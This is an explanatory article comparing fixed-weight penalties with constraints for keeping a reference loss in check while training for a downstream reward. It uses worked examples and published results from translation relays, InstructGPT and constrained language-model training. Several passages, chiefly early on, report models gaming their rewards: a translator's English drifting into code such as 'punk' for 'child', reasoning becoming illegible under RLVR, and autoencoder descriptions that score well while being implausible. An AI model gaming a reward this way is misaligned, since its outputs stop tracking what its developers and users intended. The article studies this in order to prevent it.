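# Treating the Fixed-Reference Loss as a Constraint Rather Than a Weighted Penalty

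## Two ways to combine a reference loss with a downstream reward

Many machine-learning systems contain a learned component whose output feeds another part of the system. For example, an encoder compresses images for a classifier, or a translator supplies text to a second translator. The component can learn from two signals at once. The first is the fixed-reference loss, or reference loss, which is the component's average error on reference data, a fixed set of examples with accepted targets, such as French sentences paired with human-written English translations. The second is the downstream reward, a score for how well the whole system does when it uses the component.

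Training that raises the reward can also raise the reference loss, so developers need a rule for combining the two. The usual rule is to multiply the reference loss by a fixed penalty weight, subtract the result from the reward, and train to increase the total. The weight determines how much reward makes up for a given amount of reference loss. The alternative is to train for as much reward as possible while keeping the reference loss within a threshold, which is the most loss developers will accept.

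### A translator in a relay

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, showed the problem in a small system. One neural network translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. The French-to-English translator is the component, and the full French-to-German pipeline is the larger system. The researchers first trained both networks on translated TED talks, then trained the pair on image captions. During caption training, the French-to-English translator's reward was the log-probability that the second network assigned to the correct German caption. The reward included no term for the quality of the intermediate English. Each caption also had a human English version, but the researchers used it only for evaluation.

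The German BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a caption about an old man looking at a table, the English translation had "a old teaching" in place of the man and then repeated "table" over and over. One trained model used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions whose human version contained "child", although no training text linked the two words. The German translator had learned to translate "punk" as *Kind* (German for "child"), so the substitution did not lower the reward.

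This drift improved German translation only a little. When Lee and colleagues froze the French-to-English translator and trained only its partner, German BLEU still reached 22.37. Training both raised German BLEU by about two more points but lowered English BLEU by nearly fifteen.

### Why reward alone invites gaming

Gaming means raising the downstream reward in ways its designers did not want. The relay could be gamed because the reward depended on the English only through its effect on the German translator. Any code that both networks shared would score as well as correct English.

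*Over Optimization*, Lambert's chapter in an online textbook on training language models from human feedback, distinguishes this failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A model that games its reward can do well on new examples too, because the reward no longer tracks the goal. Scoring held-out captions with the same reward would therefore not have exposed the "punk" failure.

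The relay is an old, small system, but newer ones drift too. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes growing drift in the most advanced language models, whose text has become odd, ungrammatical and occasionally illegible. The paper's explanation, which would also fit the relay, is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores the final answer and does not constrain the reasoning that leads to it, whereas supervised training on reference text limits how far that reasoning can drift.

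Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, trained a system with almost the same structure as the relay. In their natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation (a list of numbers from inside a language model) in writing, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The reward is how accurately the activation is rebuilt. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, but the reward does not guarantee that. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a test in which such a system started from entirely implausible statements. It reached nearly the same accuracy, and 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible.

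A reference loss removes some of this freedom. If the relay's training had also included human French-English pairs, writing "punk" for *enfant* would have raised the loss on every pair that mentions a child. The loss constrains words only to the extent that they appear in the reference data, so TED talks do little to constrain words that appear mainly in captions.

### The fixed weight

Write D for the downstream reward and R for the reference loss. The usual method is to

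maximise D − λR

where λ (lambda) is the penalty weight. The developer picks it before training and leaves it alone.

The best-known example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Human labellers ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the language model to give answers with high predicted scores. This made it worse than GPT-3 at several standard tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. To counter this, Ouyang and colleagues added 27.8 times the log-likelihood of text from GPT-3's original training data to the objective. Log-likelihood is the language-modelling loss with its sign reversed, so this subtracts 27.8 times a reference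 loss. (A separate penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, discouraged the model from moving far from its starting point.) The log-likelihood term greatly reduced the drop in performance on the standard tasks, and labellers' preferences hardly changed, though the larger models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3.

The method is still in use. When Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter language model, in 2025, it added an auxiliary loss of the same kind to the reinforcement-learning objective, using hand-selected, high-quality samples that the developers did not want the model to forget. The objective in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the successor model, has no such loss, only a reward term and a penalty on large changes between updates.

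Varying the weight shows its effect most clearly. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) returned to the French-English-German relay and added a reference loss on the data from the networks' first round of training. With a weight of 0.1, German BLEU rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Weights of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but German BLEU ended 0.9 and 3.6 points, respectively, below that of the alternative method the paper proposes.

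A weight that works at first may later stop working. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, found that the penalised relay's English held up for a while and then collapsed suddenly at around 150,000 training steps. A larger weight only delayed the collapse, and it also lowered the German score. A limit on the reference loss might have missed the collapse too, because that loss covered TED talks and the collapse showed up in captions, so the result doesn't clearly favour thresholds.

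Reward and reference loss do not always conflict. Lee and colleagues tried a related guard, a bonus for English that a separate language model rated as probable. With a language model trained on Wikipedia text, English BLEU recovered to 21.63 and German rose from 24.51 to 26.88. They call such terms constraints, but each is a penalty because it enters the reward with a fixed coefficient. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) adds a weighted loss on earlier data to the loss on a new task, and argues that a large enough model can learn the new task without changing its predictions on the old data. The choice between a weight and a threshold therefore matters mainly when increasing the reward also raises the reference loss.

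### The threshold

The alternative is to

maximise D subject to R ≤ ε

where ε (epsilon) is the threshold. A setting of the component is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and the distance between its loss and the threshold is the slack. Infeasible settings are out, however much reward they bring.

A one-variable example shows how the two formulations relate. Let x be how far training has moved the component from the setting that best fits the reference data. Let the downstream reward be D = 4x, which rises at a constant rate, and let the reference loss be R = x², which starts at zero and rises faster as x grows.

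When ε = 0.25, the feasible values of x run from −0.5 to 0.5. Reward grows with x, so the best feasible choice is x = 0.5, where D = 2 and R = 0.25.

With the penalty, we maximise 4x − λx², where λ is the weight. The slope, 4 − 2λx, is zero at the maximum, x = 2/λ. A weight of 1 gives x = 2 and a reference loss of 4. A weight of 10 gives x = 0.2 and a loss of 0.04. A weight of 4 gives x = 0.5, the same answer as the threshold.

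The 4 also comes out of the constrained problem itself. The standard way to solve such a problem is to fold the constraint into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = D − λ(R − ε) = 4x − λ(x² − 0.25)

In this expression, λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It cannot be negative, and the developer does not choose it. The solution is a balance point, where x maximizes L and λ minimizes it. If x breaks the limit, R − ε is positive, and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If x is feasible, the lowest value L can take is D, at λ = 0. Searching over both numbers therefore excludes every infeasible x and ranks the feasible ones by reward, as the constrained problem requires. The balance point is x = 0.5 and λ = 4.

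In a blog post on making training objectives easier to tune, Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova observe that the Lagrangian looks just like the old weighted sum. It is D − λR plus λε, which does not contain x, so for any given λ the same x is best in both. The difference is that with a constraint, in practice, an algorithm finds λ during training, raising it while the loss is above the threshold and lowering it while the loss is below.

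The multiplier also measures how fast the best achievable reward rises as the threshold is loosened. For any threshold ε in the example, the best x is √ε and the reward is 4√ε. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the reward from 2 to about 2.04, a gain of about 4 per unit of threshold, which is the multiplier. This rate holds only for small changes, since the multiplier is 20 at a threshold of 0.01 and 2 at a threshold of 1. A developer who finds a high multiplier at the end of training knows that the limit is holding back a good deal of reward, and can ask whether it needs to be so tight.

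The multiplier λ is sometimes zero. Suppose some other feature of the system kept x from going above 0.3. The reference loss would then be 0.09, with slack of 0.16, and loosening the threshold would gain nothing, so λ = 0. This is an example of complementary slackness, the rule that at the solution either the loss equals the threshold or the multiplier is zero, which can be written as λ(R − ε) = 0. A fixed weight, by contrast, keeps trading reward for lower reference loss even where the loss is already acceptable.

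### Multiplying the reward by ten

Rewards often change scale for routine reasons. A developer of the relay might replace the average log-probability per German word with the sum over the sentence. With ten-word sentences, every reward becomes ten times as large, even though the standard for good German is the same. In the example, D becomes 40x.

| Downstream reward | Rule | x | Reference loss | Multiplier |
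|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | weight 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | – |
| 4x | threshold 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 40x | weight 4 | 5 | 25 | – |
| 40x | threshold 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |

With the weight still at 4, the best x is now 5 and the reference loss is 25, a hundred times what it was. The threshold still gives x = 0.5, and the multiplier rises to 40 to offset the larger reward. InstructGPT's weight of 27.8 also depends on the scale of its reward model's scores, and a reward model with more widely spread scores would need a different weight.

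The developer can keep the same threshold when D changes, but not when the reference loss is rescaled. If the reference loss is multiplied by ten, the developer has to change the threshold to 2.5 and the weight to 0.4.

The table also does not show that the threshold finds a better answer, because the penalty gives x = 0.5 again if the weight is raised to 40 along with the reward. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a general version of this for convex problems. Convex here means that the reference loss curves upward like a bowl and the reward is straight or curves downward. If such a problem has a solution with a multiplier, that solution is also optimal for the penalty with a fixed weight equal to the multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues call the fixed penalty the wrong default wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, but they grant that it is a principled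 method in convex problems, provided one knows the right weight.

In this example, the right weight and the threshold give the same answer, so any advantage of constraints must come from something else. One possible advantage is that a developer doesn't need to know the right weight. The weight of 4 came from solving the constrained problem, and a developer who starts from a weight has to find it some other way, usually by training repeatedly. A threshold is at least in the same units as the loss it limits, though someone still has to decide that 0.25 is acceptable and 0.3 is not. The other possible advantage is that constraints may still work when the problem isn't convex, as is generally the case in neural network training, where there may be no right weight to find.

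## Deciding between a constraint and a penalty

Whether a right weight exists depends on how the reward and the reference loss trade off, and a developer can rarely see that trade-off in full.

Maximising the penalised objective D − λR always solves some constrained problem. The component that maximises it has the highest reward D of any component whose reference loss R is no higher than its own, because another component with more reward and no more loss would have a higher total. But the developer learns that problem's loss threshold only after training, by measuring the loss, and there may be no weight that gives the threshold they wanted.

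### When some weight works

Ramirez and colleagues state their convex result for minimisation: minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε. Here f can be the downstream reward with its sign reversed, and g the reference loss. The result needs three conditions:

- f and g are differentiable and convex, and the set of allowed x is convex too, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.
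- The solution, x*, lies inside that set and not on its edge.
- An optimal multiplier, λ*, exists at x*.

Then x* also minimises f + λ*g. The slopes of f and λ*g cancel at x*, so their sum is flat there. The sum is convex because both its parts are, and a convex function is at its lowest wherever it is flat.

The third condition can fail when no point has a reference loss strictly below the threshold. In the earlier example, with reward 4x and reference loss x², a threshold of zero makes x = 0 the only feasible point. The penalty gives x = 2/λ, which approaches zero as the weight λ grows but never reaches it.

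Ties can also prevent a penalty from singling out the constrained solution. Suppose the reward and the reference loss both equal x, which runs from 0 to 1. With a loss threshold of 0.5, the constrained solution is x* = 0.5 and the optimal multiplier is 1. But with that weight the penalised objective is x − 1·x, which is zero for every x, so 0.5 scores no better than 0.9. The convex result guarantees that x* is one of the solutions to the penalised problem, but uniqueness requires some curvature.

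Apart from such ties, a developer with a convex problem can reach every worthwhile trade-off by varying the weight. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) adds that no other algorithm can beat training with a well-chosen weight on such problems, if training runs to convergence.

### A problem that no weight solves

Ramirez and colleagues then give a problem that breaks the first condition:

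minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

As x increases from 0 to π/2, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1. We can treat −cos x as the reward and sin x as the reference loss. If the reference loss can be at most ε = 0.5, the best choice is the largest x allowed, π/6 (30 degrees), where cos x is about 0.866.

The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the weight.

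| Weight c | Total at x = 0 | Total at x = π/6 | Total at x = π/2 | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1.016 | 0.3 | x = π/2 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.155 | 0.577 | x = π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 1 | tie between 0 and π/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.866 | 2 | x = 0 |

No weight puts the minimum at π/6. Any weight below 1 puts it at π/2, where the reference loss is twice the limit, and any weight above 1 puts it at 0, which respects the limit but gives up all the reward the limit allows.

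The weight of 0.577 is the optimal multiplier, which for this problem is ε/√(1 − ε²). As a multiplier should, it makes the total flat at π/6. But the total curves downward, so π/6 has the highest total of any x in the range. Gradient descent with this weight moves to 0 if it starts below π/6 and to π/2 if it starts above.

The problem can still be hard to solve when it is stated as a constraint. If training adjusts the multiplier in the simplest way, x and λ circle the solution without converging. Ramirez and colleagues had to modify the update, and then reached the right x at all eight thresholds they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

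### The shape of the Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of outcomes where one objective cannot improve without the other getting worse. In this example, it is the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) formed by the points (cos x, sin x). Lower is better on both axes, so the ideal outcome is the origin, and the curve bulges away from it.

A fixed weight sets the slope of a set of parallel lines on this plot, and all points on a given line have the same total. Minimising the total means finding the line closest to the origin that still touches the curve. Because the curve bulges away from the origin, that line always touches it at one of its ends. Changing the weight changes the slope, which can only change which end the line touches.

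The front for 4x and x² bulges towards the ideal corner, so the ruler last touches it somewhere in the middle, and tilting the ruler moves the contact point smoothly along the curve. A threshold is instead a horizontal line at sin x = 0.5, which crosses the quarter circle at x = π/6 regardless of which way the curve bulges.

This explanation comes from Degrave and Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021). They trained two models with the same losses and optimiser. Changing the weight moved one model's result along the front, while every weight led the other model to one of two extremes. Only the model differed, so whether the weight is tunable depends on the set of outcomes the model's parameters can reach. A loss that is convex in the model's *output* is not enough to make it tunable.

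Degrave and Korshunova add that most real fronts mix both shapes, so a small change of weight can make the result jump, and that nobody can plot the front for a practical network. A developer therefore usually can't prove that a penalty will work or that it will fail. The best available hint is a sweep over several weights. If the results bunch at two extremes with nothing in between, the front may have a stretch that no weight can reach.

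### When mixtures are possible

Suppose the developer in the cosine problem can choose x at random, using x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half. The average of sin x is then 0.5, which meets the limit. The average of cos x is also 0.5, much better than the 0.866 at π/6. Changing the probabilities gives every point on the straight line between the two ends of the quarter circle, so the outward bulge no longer matters.

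The difference of 0.366 between those two values is the duality gap. The lowest value of the Lagrangian, cos x + λ(sin x − 0.5), depends on λ, and the highest it can be is 0.5, at λ = 1. The multiplier method in effect computes the optimal value as though mixtures were available, so a gap of zero means that mixing would gain nothing.

A fixed weight is not enough, even with mixing. At a weight of 1, both ends and every mixture of them have a total of 1, including mixtures that break the limit, so choosing among them requires another criterion.

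Language model training usually meets both conditions. A language model assigns probabilities to possible responses, so a mixture of two models is also a set of probabilities over responses. Developers also usually penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the trained model near its starting point, and this penalty provides the curvature.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use this to prove that a penalty can reproduce a constrained optimum. They want a model to earn high reward while still expressing a range of perspectives on questions where people reasonably disagree. They maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model, under the constraint that the mix of perspectives in the responses stays within a KL divergence of ε from a target mix.

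Their lemma covers any ε above zero and below the divergence that training without the constraint would produce. For each such ε there is a positive penalty weight that gives the same unique solution as the constraint. The proof runs as follows:

1. The objective is strictly concave (it curves downward everywhere), so the constrained problem has only one solution.
2. A model that matches the target mix exactly satisfies the constraint with slack, which guarantees that a multiplier exists.
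3. The multiplier cannot be zero, because the unconstrained solution breaks the limit.
4. With the multiplier fixed, the penalised objective is also strictly concave. It therefore has a single maximum, which must be the constrained solution.

The lemma assumes a single prompt with a finite set of responses, each with nonzero probability under the base model, and assumes that training can choose any probabilities over them. It fails at ε = 0, where in general no finite weight matches the target exactly.

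The right weight exists but, as before, it depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose that a prompt has two answers, one for each perspective, that the base model gives each half the time, and that the target is also half and half. Let w be the weight on divergence from the target, and let the weight on divergence from the base model be 0.25. The formulas of Dierking and colleagues then reduce to

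log-odds of the better-rewarded answer = reward difference / (0.25 + w)

With a reward difference of 1 and no penalty (w = 0), the model gives the better-rewarded answer 98% of the time. A weight of w = 1 lowers this to 69%, with a divergence of 0.074 from the target. A constraint with a threshold of 0.074 would have the same effect. If the reward difference doubles, the same weight gives 83% and a divergence of 0.24. To keep the divergence at 0.074, the developer would have to raise the weight to 2.25.

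The training objective that Dierking and colleagues derive uses one weight for all prompts, so a prompt with a larger reward difference would drift further from its target than one with a smaller difference. A shared weight corresponds to a limit on the average divergence across prompts, so a developer who needs the limit to hold on each prompt would need a separate weight for each. Dierking and colleagues chose the penalty anyway because they considered the hard constraint impractical to enforce during training.

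### Which picture fits a neural network

A real network can't produce every possible distribution, and its outputs depend on its parameters in a non-convex way. Several groups have concluded that the resulting duality gap shrinks as the network becomes more expressive.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, study language models that turn questions into database queries. Their problem is convex over all response distributions but not over the network's parameters. They prove that the duality gap is at most

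(β + B + BΛ)ν

where β is the weight on the KL penalty, B is a cap on the size of the reward and constraint values, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers in a slightly altered problem. The important term is ν, which measures how closely the network can imitate an arbitrary distribution. If it can imitate them all perfectly, ν is zero and so is the gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, likewise prove that methods based on multipliers can find the best constrained model up to a gap of this kind. Not all of the theory gets this far. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves the extension to a network's parameters for future work, because the problem can become non-convex.

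Models that give a single definite output, such as classifiers, cannot choose between rules at random, but they may not need to. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that the duality gap is zero over a rich enough space of classifiers, even when the losses are not convex. The main conditions are that no single input has positive probability and that a classifier can follow one rule on some inputs and another rule on the rest. Splitting the inputs this way has the same effect on the average loss as choosing between the rules at random.

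That is reassuring about the gap, but the component could still meet a limit on its average loss while doing very badly on some inputs. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) constrains the loss on individual examples instead, which greatly reduced the largest losses. Richer models have smaller gaps in that setting too.

For actual networks, Chamon and colleagues bound the gap by (1 + Λ)Mν, where M limits how quickly the losses change with the output. A stricter threshold raises the multipliers, which increases Λ and loosens the bound. In the earlier example, the multiplier was 2 at a threshold of 1 and 20 at a threshold of 0.01, so the bound for the same network would be about seven times as large at the stricter threshold.

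A small gap means only that the two problems have similar best values, so it doesn't guarantee a feasible component. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) shows that if the main loss curves enough as a function of the network's output, every solution at the optimal multiplier comes close to achieving the best value and meeting the limit, and richer networks come closer. A fixed penalty with that multiplier as its weight would therefore come close too.

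In their experiment, they trained a small network to predict reoffending, with limits on how much its predictions could change when they altered a person's recorded gender or race. Once accuracy had settled, the network still violated at least one limit at 85% of the training steps shown, even though the multipliers were adjusting throughout. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as they increased the network's capacity. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) proved in *AL-CoLe* that a modified Lagrangian with a squared term for violations can remove the gap entirely under mild conditions.

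However, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that fixed weights can miss parts of the Pareto front even in two-layer linear networks. The failures it analyses include cases where the shared layer has only one unit, or one unit fewer than there are tasks. Networks this narrow have a large ν, so the result is consistent with the bounds above.

For a large language model, then, the cosine example probably overstates the danger, since some fixed weight is likely to come close to the constrained solution. This is a judgement, because nobody has a practical way to measure ν for a large model, and the bounds assume that training finds the best possible parameters and that the reward stays fixed. In the French-English-German relay, the reward for a given English sentence changed during training, as the German translator was learning too. The case for a constraint is stronger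 for small components, and for those that must give one definite output to a system that responds in a complicated way.

### A threshold that turns into a weight

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) formulates the problem with a constraint but solves it with a penalty. A developer trains an aligned language model on a new task and wants to preserve its safe behaviour, using substitute data because the original safety data may be unavailable. The goal is to minimise the loss on the new task while keeping the loss on the substitute data at or below ε₁. To solve this, the paper drops the limit and adds the substitute loss to the task loss with a fixed weight λ.

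Their first bound concerns safety, measured as how far the model's loss on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible loss. This excess is at most 2C/λ, where C limits the size of the log-probabilities, plus terms for the mismatch between the substitute and original data. The 2C/λ term comes from comparing the trained model with one that fits the substitute data perfectly. The trained model has the lower total loss, so λ times its extra loss on the substitute data cannot exceed its gain on the task, which is at most 2C.

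Their second bound concerns capability. The excess loss on the new task is at most λ times a measure of conflict, which adds up how much the two datasets' target responses differ on each prompt they share.

A larger weight therefore improves the safety bound and worsens the capability bound. Neither bound contains the threshold ε₁. A developer who wanted the extra loss on the substitute data to be at most 0.1 could set λ to 20C, but that value covers the worst case and may be far larger than the model needs. Changing the weight doesn't shrink the mismatch terms, and neither would a threshold, because it would apply to the same substitute data. If the datasets have no prompts in common, the capability bound is zero for every weight, so there is no trade-off to tune.

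In the experiments, varying the weight from 0.1 to 0.9 on a seven-billion-parameter model produced a trade-off curve, with the safety loss rising as the task loss fell. Unlike in the cosine example, adjusting the weight controlled the trade-off. However, the "safety" data was a general set of instructions for tasks such as summarising and reasoning, so the experiments did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

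Chen, Shen and colleagues also analyse a limit, ε₂, on how far the model's parameters may move. Here the safety bound does contain ε₂ and grows with it. They enforced this limit with a penalty too, reasoning that a smaller ε₂ amounts to a larger weight. That is reasonable for drawing a curve, but a developer who had promised to stay within a given ε₁ or ε₂ would still have to find a weight that keeps the model within that limit.

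### Requirement or preference

Ramirez and colleagues advise deciding whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference before choosing an algorithm. A requirement has to stay within a meaningful limit and belongs in a constraint, while a preference is something to discourage or one goal among several, and a penalty suits it better.

The same reference loss can be a constraint or a penalty, depending on what the English is for. If staff read the relay's English to check what the system is doing, the loss should be a constraint, because the English has to be intelligible and no improvement in the German makes up for calling a child a "punk". If nobody reads it, the developer might add a reference loss only because more natural English helps the German, as it did when Lee and colleagues rewarded probable English. Natural English is then only a preference, so the loss can be a penalty, with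 whichever weight gives the best German.

Developers can use a constraint where a penalty would fit better, or the reverse. *ConstrainedSQL* requires at least 95% of responses to have the right format and at least 95% to contain a query that runs. Both are natural requirements, because a query that doesn't run is useless. The paper also requires at least 95% of responses to exceed a length of 300, which looks much more like a preference.

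Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty is simple to use, since it needs only one loss and a standard optimiser, with no multipliers to update. They reply that multiplier methods keep most of the usual training procedure and added only about 5% and 2% to the running time in two small tests. They also grant that a penalty with moderate tuning is often an adequate baseline, but argue that a good trade-off can still fail to meet a requirement and that repeated tuning has its own drawbacks.

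This second reply is weaker than it looks, because a developer using a penalty can train with several weights, measure the reference loss each time and reject every component above the limit. The requirement is then just as firm, although the search may be wasteful. Ramirez and colleagues object that a limit checked only after training is easier to relax when doing so would gain a little more reward. That worry is fair, but constrained training needs the same check, as the violations in the reoffending experiment show. With either method, a developer can hold to the limit by writing it down beforehand and rejecting components that exceed it.

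Ramirez and colleagues agree that a penalty may be better for quantities with no natural limit, because a threshold would separate acceptable from unacceptable values more sharply than the problem justifies. InstructGPT's extra loss on pretraining text seems to be an example, since Ouyang and colleagues describe no score on the standard tasks below which the model would have been unacceptable.

They also accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve, but argue that this is a reason to build better methods, not to solve a different problem. They acknowledge that a limit met on training data may not hold on new data, but reply that penalties do not generalise any better.

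A developer who has a requirement to meet can still use a fixed weight. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) starts from a constraint and shows that the optimal multiplier turns the problem into an ordinary unconstrained one. The threshold then determines the weight. An objective can also combine constraints and penalties. *ConstrainedSQL* constrains format and whether queries run, but uses a fixed-weight KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point and states no limit on that distance.

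## Choosing what to constrain and setting the threshold

Developers constrain the loss on reference data, a task metric such as accuracy, or the KL divergence from a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the component from before training.

### Loss, divergence or accuracy

The loss on reference data measures how little probability the component gives to the accepted targets. Computing it takes only one pass through the component per example, and gradient descent can lower it directly. However, it doesn't cover anything missing from the data, and its value is hard to interpret. For a language model, the average loss is the entropy of the data (the unpredictability that no model could remove) plus the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. Nobody knows the entropy of good English translations, so a loss of 2 might be nearly perfect or poor.

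A limit on KL divergence from a reference model needs prompts but no accepted targets. In the French-English-German relay, it could cover captions even if the only human translations were of TED talks. One drawback is that the reference model has to process the responses too. Another is that KL divergence measures change rather than quality, so if the starting translator got a word wrong, correcting it uses up part of the limit, just as a new mistake would.

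The direction of the KL divergence affects what a limit on it allows. Suppose the starting model gives each of two good answers half the time, and training pushes the first answer up to 99%. Forward KL, which averages over the starting model's answers, is then 1.61. Reverse KL, which averages over the trained model's answers, is 0.64. If the second answer's share falls from 1% to 0.01%, forward KL rises to 3.91 but reverse KL only to 0.69. A limit of 0.7 on reverse KL would therefore let the second answer disappear. The KL penalty in InstructGPT is a reverse KL.

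*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task. The experiment used a toy problem small enough to train to convergence many times. A small network learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained further on the digits alone, with any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Forgetting was the drop in accuracy on clothing.

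For each candidate measure, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and recorded R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. R² was 0.96 for forward KL and 0.93 for reverse KL, but at most 0.58 for changes in the network's weights and 0.55 for changes in its internal activations. In their language-model experiments, forward KL had an R² of 0.71. They measured both divergences on the new task's inputs, so a developer can track them without data from the old tasks.

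They also tested whether a small divergence by itself reduces forgetting. In the toy problem, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than ordinary supervised training. The researchers then worked out the set of fully correct labels closest in KL to the starting network, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence for preferring a KL limit to a limit on how far the parameters move, such as the one Chen, Shen and colleagues analysed. It is weaker evidence that a KL threshold will protect a given skill. Shenfeld and colleagues did not train with a threshold, and at an R² of 0.71, two models with the same divergence can forget quite different amounts. They had no explanation for why a larger divergence disrupts old skills, and they did not test the largest models.

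Forward KL can be estimated from a reference loss. If the starting model writes responses to a fixed set of prompts and these responses serve as the reference data, the rise in the component's loss on them since the start of training is an estimate of forward KL. A developer with no human targets can therefore limit forward KL with the same code that limits a reference loss.

Accuracy is often closest to what users care about, but it is harder to train on. An answer is either right or wrong, which gives no direct gradient, so training has to sample answers and reinforce the correct ones. Accuracy estimates are also noisy. If a model is right 85% of the time, its measured accuracy on 128 questions with one answer each has a standard error of about three percentage points. Accuracy also ignores everything except the final answer, so a model could meet the limit while its reasoning became illegible.

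If there are good examples of the behaviour to protect, the loss on them is the obvious quantity to limit. Forward KL fits better when there are too many old skills to list.

### Which side to limit

The general form maximises a downstream reward and limits a reference loss. Few published systems do exactly that.

One of the closest examples comes from machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget specific knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text, while keeping the rest. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) minimises a forget loss while limiting the model's ordinary loss on a retain set. The forget loss is low when the model's predictions on the unwanted text are close to uniform. The retain set is reference data, so this is a limit on reference loss, but the objective is a second loss rather than the performance of a larger system.

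GECO (Rezende and Viola, 2018) is less closely related. It trains autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. GECO minimises the KL divergence between the codes and a simple prior distribution, subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. That error is a reference loss, with each image as its own target, but the objective does not involve a downstream reward.

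Constrained versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have downstream rewards, but they mostly constrain those rewards, for example by requiring a minimum safety score. The KL divergence usually stays in the objective as a penalty. Results from GECO and constrained RLHF are therefore better evidence of how well constraints work in general than of how well limits on reference loss work.

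Two recent unlearning methods reverse the roles. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) minimises the retain loss while requiring the model's loss on the unwanted text to be at least a set value. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) minimises an image generator's KL divergence from the pretrained model while either requiring a minimum distance from the unwanted content or capping the likelihood of producing it. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses both arrangements in turn, first shortening a model's reasoning subject to a minimum accuracy, then raising accuracy subject to a maximum length.

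| System | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| General form | Maximise downstream reward | Reference loss at most ε |
| Entesari and colleagues | Minimise forget loss | Retain loss at most slightly above its starting value |
| GECO | Minimise KL from a prior | Reconstruction error at most a set value |
| *ConstrainedSQL* | Maximise reward minus a KL penalty | At least 95% of responses meet each of several standards |
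| Choi and colleagues | Minimise retain loss | Loss on unwanted text at least a set value |
| Khalafi and colleagues | Minimise KL from the pretrained model | Distance from unwanted content at least a set value, or its likelihood at most a set value |
| Wu and colleagues, stage one | Minimise length of reasoning | Accuracy at most slightly below the starting model's |
| Wu and colleagues, stage two | Maximise accuracy | Length at most slightly above stage one's |

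In simple problems, both arrangements can reach the same solution. In the earlier example, with reward 4x and reference loss x², maximising the reward with a loss of at most 0.25 gives x = 0.5 and a reward of 2. Minimising the loss with a reward of at least 2 also gives x = 0.5. The multiplier is 4 in the first problem and its reciprocal, 0.25, in the second.

Limiting the loss and requiring a minimum reward have different effects when the reward changes scale. If the reward is multiplied by ten, to 40x, the limit on the loss still gives x = 0.5. A minimum reward of 2 now gives x = 0.05, because x needs to be only a tenth as large to reach it. A developer who constrains the reward instead of the loss therefore loses the protection against rescaling that made the threshold attractive.

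The choice of constraint also determines which goal training keeps improving once the constraint is met. When the two goals conflict, training improves the objective until the constrained quantity reaches its threshold. A developer who allows the reference loss to rise by 1% should expect it to rise by 1%, even if the last part of that rise adds very little reward. If the developer sets a minimum reward instead, training stops increasing the reward once it reaches that minimum and works on reducing the reference loss. This suits cases where "enough" reward is easy to define. It may also reduce gaming, since training is less likely to push an imperfect reward to extremes.

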